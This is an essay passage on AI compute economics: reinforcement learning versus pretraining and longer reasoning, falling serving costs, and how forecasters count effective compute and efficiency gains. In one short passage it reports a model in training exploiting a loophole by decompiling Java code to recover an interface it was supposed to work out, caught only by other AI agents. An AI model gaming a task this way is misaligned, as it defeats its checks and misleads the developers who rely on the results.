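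Reuse may also explain why the companies' split looks so different from the best splits in research. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, RL's best share grew with the total budget but stayed under a third. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model of training, also finds that pretraining should get the largest share, but that RL's best share rises with the budget only up to a point and then falls. Neither study counts the higher running costs of a larger base model, which give a developer with many users a reason to favour RL.

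Anthropic's Kaplan put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10²⁶ operations each, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a later clarification on Twitter that this figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov takes "most" to mean that the biggest models may have used more, and guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI priced DeepSeek's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining at about $6 million. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $200 million. An RL operation probably costs more than a pretraining one, since chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Even at several times the price, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would be a small part of Anthropic's compute bill, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

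Cursor reportedly used more compute on Composer 1.5 after pretraining than during it, but has since returned to pretraining. In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute.

### Ten times the RL or three times the tokens

Ord's rule that ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as three times the tokens allows a comparison in dollars. Take a company that spends $1 billion running a model over its working life. Tripling the tokens in every answer would add $2 billion, and the RL alternative costs this much:

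| RL spending, before and after | Added cost of RL | Added cost of tripling the tokens | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | $0.09 billion | $2 billion | RL |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.9 billion | $2 billion | RL |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion | Tokens |

A company that has spent *R* on RL and will spend *D* on deployment must spend 9*R* more to increase its RL compute tenfold, or 2*D* more to use three times as many tokens in deployment. RL is cheaper if *R* is below about 22% of *D*, or $220 million in this example.

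The threshold is lower if only some answers need the higher score. If hard questions account for a tenth of the deployment bill, tripling the tokens on those alone adds $0.2 billion, and raising RL spending from $100 million to $1 billion is no longer worth it. Research costs also weaken the case for RL. If every dollar in the final run requires two dollars of experiments, the extra $0.9 billion becomes $2.7 billion.

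However, deployment spending has grown quickly, and the RL budget worth paying for grows with it. If deployment spending rises fourfold a year, that budget would rise tenfold in about 20 months. OpenAI scaled up RL faster than that, by tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3.

Anthropic's figures for late 2026 show how much depends on what counts as RL spending. Less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). By the third quarter, its compute spending had reached an annual rate of about $40 billion. If the share for customers held, deployment now costs at most $13 billion a year, and tripling the tokens would add at most $26 billion. The threshold for RL would then be about $3 billion for a model used for a year and $1 billion for one replaced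 after four months.

A $200 million training run is well below either threshold. Even if all of it were RL, a tenfold increase would add $1.8 billion. But if SemiAnalysis's 55% applies to Anthropic, the company spends about $22 billion a year on RL and other later training, and a tenfold increase would add nearly $200 billion. So RL is still a good deal only if Anthropic can enlarge its biggest run without enlarging the research around it in proportion. Epoch AI expects research costs to come closer to the cost of the final runs as the methods mature, which would help.

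Anthropic would also find it hard to absorb the cost of longer answers. Its compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If a third of that went on serving customers, tripling the tokens with no increase in revenue would raise compute costs to about 97% of revenue. But many customers pay by the token, so they would bear much of the extra cost, and some would use the model less.

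### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord expects per-use costs to matter more and more. If scaling RL becomes too expensive, longer reasoning is the main way left to turn compute into better results, and its cost recurs with every use. In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that these costs can't be spread over more users, but doubts that they will last. The price of reaching any given level of capability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

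Its example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold instead of ninefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall per year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

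The savings come from training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, serving each token with less work, and using newer chips that lower the price of computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using a large collection of prices for running benchmarks. Part of its data came from Epoch AI, so the agreement is not fully independent.

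At these rates, the price of an answer that takes 30 times as many tokens falls to that of the original answer in about a year and a half to two years, and one that takes 100 times as many gets there in two to three years. A firm that wants a particular job done can wait, but this doesn't work for a firm that always wants the best model, because developers keep putting the savings into longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in total spending, which keeps rising because usage grows faster than unit costs fall.

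Epoch AI cautions that the measured fall in price may exaggerate the real one, because models probably can't shrink indefinitely without losing general ability, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks. Some of the fall may also depend on RL scaling, which Ord expects to end. By his rule, a 100-fold increase in RL compute cuts the tokens needed for a given score by a factor of ten, about the size of the drop on FrontierMath. If developers stop scaling RL, this part of the saving would slow too.

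More recent figures suggest that serving costs are still falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work for agents, before counting any savings from smaller or more concise models. Cheaper models have also kept up well on narrower tasks such as coding, where *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on an open model, rivalled GPT-5.5 at a lower price.

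### Limits other than money

A training run also takes time, and more chips don't always shorten it. In RL, the model has to finish a round of attempts before the training program can learn from them, and attempts at realistic tasks are slow. Lambert shows data from Microsoft's AI division on a million attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took 7 minutes for maths and science and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns.

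At step 8,000 of training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero averaged about 9,000 tokens per response. If each step took 7 minutes, 8,000 steps would take 39 days. At 93 minutes each, they would take 17 months, even with unlimited chips. Developers can overlap steps by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. They can also use extra chips to run more attempts per step, which gives a clearer signal without adding steps.

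Longer episodes also make each attempt harder to learn from. Cursor's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end provides little information about which of the model's decisions helped. To address this, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model went wrong and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

Good tasks are also scarce. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or write enough varied problems, and Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Tasks made in such numbers have loopholes. In one task, the model decompiled Java code to recover an interface it was supposed to work out, and Cursor needed other AI agents to catch such cases. Checking the model's work also takes compute. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about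 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, and many RL tasks now need a second language model to grade the attempts.

Finally, training runs compete for chips with users, whose long answers take chip time that could go to RL. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. OpenAI and Anthropic have scaled RL faster than that, partly by moving chips from pretraining. SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of their compute used for RL and later training rose from 5% to 55%, which alone is an elevenfold increase. Moving the remaining compute would less than double it.

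## How should reinforcement learning and inference enter an effective-compute count?

Forecasters who want a single number for a developer's progress usually convert everything into effective compute, the compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the usual definition:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If new methods reach a given score with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is three. If a developer also uses three times as much compute, its effective compute grows ninefold, or by 0.95 tenfold increases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic, which uses them to illustrate an ordinary year of progress. Two such years of progress in a single year would be an 81-fold increase.

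The effective-compute formula suits a single pretraining run. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also improve the finished model, but forecasters have no agreed way to include them in the count.

### How forecasters add up the tenfolds

The best-known count is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It adds about half an order of magnitude a year from physical compute and another half from more efficient algorithms. Aschenbrenner compares the four-year progression from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to going from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

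Aschenbrenner separates out a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent. His chart of effective compute covers only base models, so its tenfold increases exclude these gains. RL on reasoning, which OpenAI announced three months after his essay, falls into this third category.

The compute growth assumed in the count has not held for every frontier developer. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2022, and growth of half an order of magnitude a year would give 2 × 10²⁷ for 2026. Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶, less than a twentieth of that. Since some of those models advanced the frontier, efficiency and later training must have contributed much more than the count included.

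Later forecasts mostly count RL as part of the efficiency term. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how earlier models used the human brain to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI. They then multiplied training compute by software efficiency to see when developers would reach that amount. The AI Futures model also multiplies the two, but it estimates the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons. RL and longer reasoning both lengthen those horizons, so the model counts them as efficiency without needing a rate for either. It also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and one of its forecasters thinks this assumption makes its dates slightly too early.

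This can produce very large numbers. One of the forecasters has estimated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases in effective compute. At Ord's rate, that would equal six tenfold increases in inference compute, but the forecaster doubts that any practical amount of inference could replace the step. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 passed two hours.

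Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL and other later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov estimates that a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if his result for open models also holds for closed ones. A forecast based only on effective pretraining compute would show no progress under such a cap.

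### How fast efficiency improves

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from about 2 to 60 times, largely because they hold different things fixed.

The oldest estimate in wide use comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the losses of 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months implies annual gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. The estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023.

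Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held a score on a capability index fixed instead, using the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

index score = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

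The result depends heavily on *k*. A low *k* means that extra compute explains little of the progress, so the formula attributes more of it to better methods. The result is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 family alone and 20 times using Llama 3.1, within a full range of 1 to 50. The index scores also include some gains from later training, but public data on the compute used for that training are scarce.

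The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. For each level on another capability index, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction is 16-fold a year, and the average is 60-fold when weighted by the author's judgement. Both figures include the effects of training after pretraining.

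Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a thirtyfold gain, but the method would not have helped build a model better than the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute for the small model omits the compute for its teacher.

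Small samples add to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong found yearly rates of 16 to 26 times reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

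In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every period from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

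| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2012 to 2023 | Loss on standard texts | About 3 times | Left out |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on a capability index | About 6 times | Partly included |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025 | Score already reached by another model | 16 to 60 times | Included |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Score on easy benchmarks, small models | About 1.9 times | Left out |

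Patel and Han's low figure may be too low for large models. Much research on model design made bigger runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses that benefit. Their data result may be too high for large models, because a small model has little capacity and gains more from carefully chosen text.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that efficiency, including gains from later training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also uses tenfold a year, but for effective compute as a whole, including growth in physical compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's figure implies that effective compute grows 40 times a year. After three years, that would be 64 times as much effective compute as Forethought's figure implies.

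### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but many methods save more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design where only part of the network processes each token, saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

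Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the components they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding estimates from other research kept the total below 100-fold.

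The missing gains seem to come mainly from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves to the runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times for all the changes they considered. The switch to transformers and the 2022 scaling law's better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is rough because the extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

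Their work shows two problems with adding tenfolds. First, gains from separate improvements overlap, so multiplying the individually measured gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave 7.9-fold. Second, the rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. For a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

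Part of any long-run efficiency trend may therefore come from growth in physical compute, and that part would stop if developers stopped enlarging their runs.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice because companies probably remeasure efficiency every few months, before their runs have grown much. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model. The efficiency gain is then 3.3, which multiplied by the threefold increase in compute gives the correct tenfold increase in effective compute. With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match just 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the old ones, a gain of 2.5. That gain suits a forecast in which compute stays constant, but here it gives a total of 7.5, which is too low.

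Gundlach and colleagues left RL and reasoning out of their study. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI cites a chart by Khatri and colleagues in which the newer recipe's curve rises more than twice as fast as GRPO's. But the recipe combined several changes, and the new learning rule alone steepened the curve only slightly.

### One model counted in two ways

Suppose a new model has 12 times the effective pretraining compute of its predecessor, perhaps from three times the physical compute and four times the efficiency. It also has 10 times the RL compute and uses three times as many tokens per answer. A forecaster who treats every tenfold increase as equal would add the logarithms of the three increases. A forecaster using Ord's rates would first convert the RL and inference increases into their pretraining equivalents, counting one order of magnitude of pretraining as equal to 1.5 orders of magnitude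 of inference or 3 of RL.

| Change | Tenfolds, all treated alike | Tenfolds of pretraining at Ord's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times the effective pretraining | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 times the RL | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 times the tokens | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Total | 2.56 | 1.73 |
| Total as a multiple | 360 times | 54 times |

If each GPT generation takes two tenfold increases in compute, the new model represents more than one generation of progress by the simple count and somewhat less than one by Ord's rates.

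On the ECI scale, Ho and colleagues' *k* converts to about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, or between 7 and 11 depending on the Llama family. That is close to the 10-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At 9 points per tenfold, the simple count gives a forecast gain of about 23 points, and Ord's rates give about 16. The gap of about 7 points equals about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

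Ord's rate probably gives RL too little credit. At the higher rates that better fit the evidence on language models, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and the total becomes 1.8 to 2.0 tenfolds. Even doubling Ord's RL slope gives only 2.1. The simple count of 2.6 is too high at any of these rates.

### Operations, double counts and early rates

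A cruder count adds the RL operations to the pretraining operations and takes the logarithm of the sum. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that different stages of training have different relationships between compute and capability. An operation of RL and an operation of pretraining are therefore poor substitutes in a sum. If pretraining takes 100 units, the sum undervalues RL while it is small and overvalues it later:

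| RL compute, before and after | Tenfolds from adding operations | Tenfolds at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

A count like this would have missed almost all of the step from o1 to o3. If a developer now enlarged an already huge RL budget, the count would show more than twice the gain that Ord's rate implies.

Double counting is harder to spot, because a curve of scores against RL compute may already include the benefit of longer chains of thought. If the RL rate in the worked count came from such a curve, and RL caused the threefold increase in tokens, the token row should be removed, leaving 1.4 tenfold increases, or a factor of 26. Alternatively, one can measure RL at a fixed answer length, as Ord did with the two Claude models, and count the tokens separately.

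The efficiency term can already include the gain from RL. Reasoning models scored far higher than earlier models with little extra training compute, so much of the difference counts as better methods in an index-based efficiency estimate. For example, an efficiency gain of 6 times a year compounds to 36 times over two years. If the move to reasoning models supplied a factor of 10, Epoch AI's central estimate for that step, only a factor of 3.6 remains for everything else, or 1.9 times a year. A forecaster who multiplies the full 6 by a separate factor for RL counts that step twice.

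The growth rates from the first year of reasoning models also cannot continue. At the 2025 pace of about one tenfold every four months, RL compute grows by three tenfolds a year, worth one tenfold of pretraining at Ord's rate. Once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, it will grow by 0.6 tenfolds a year, worth 0.2 tenfolds of pretraining. A forecaster who keeps the old rate therefore overestimates growth by the equivalent of 0.8 tenfolds of pretraining a year, or about 7 index points.

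The same warning applies to the jumps in capability trends. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress each sped up once when they scaled up RL, the 2025 and 2026 slopes include gains that came from RL starting at a low level. Based on SemiAnalysis's projections of the two companies' compute, little of that catch-up remains.

### Forecasting the index instead

A forecaster can avoid exchange rates between types of compute by extending the trend in a capability index such as the ECI. Better base models, more RL and longer answers all raise the score, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line for three years, to October 2028, adds 1.65 units, or about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.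 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends using the ECI to set a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

The method has a decent record so far. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, extended from o3's score on Anthropic's version of the index, gives about 172 for late 2026, four points below GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

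However, the index hides differences between models and between tasks. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench. The index also leaves out speed and price, so two models can have the same score even if one uses fifty times as many tokens. The score also depends on the choice of tests, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

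Sudden changes in the trend are also hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, their test still indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The biggest drawback of forecasting from a trend line through past scores, rather than from an effective-compute count, is that the trend line ignores what causes the gains. If growth in effective pretraining compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, a forecast based on the count would fall by 0.3 tenfolds, or nearly 3 index points, a year. The trend line wouldn't change until models trained after the slowdown came out.
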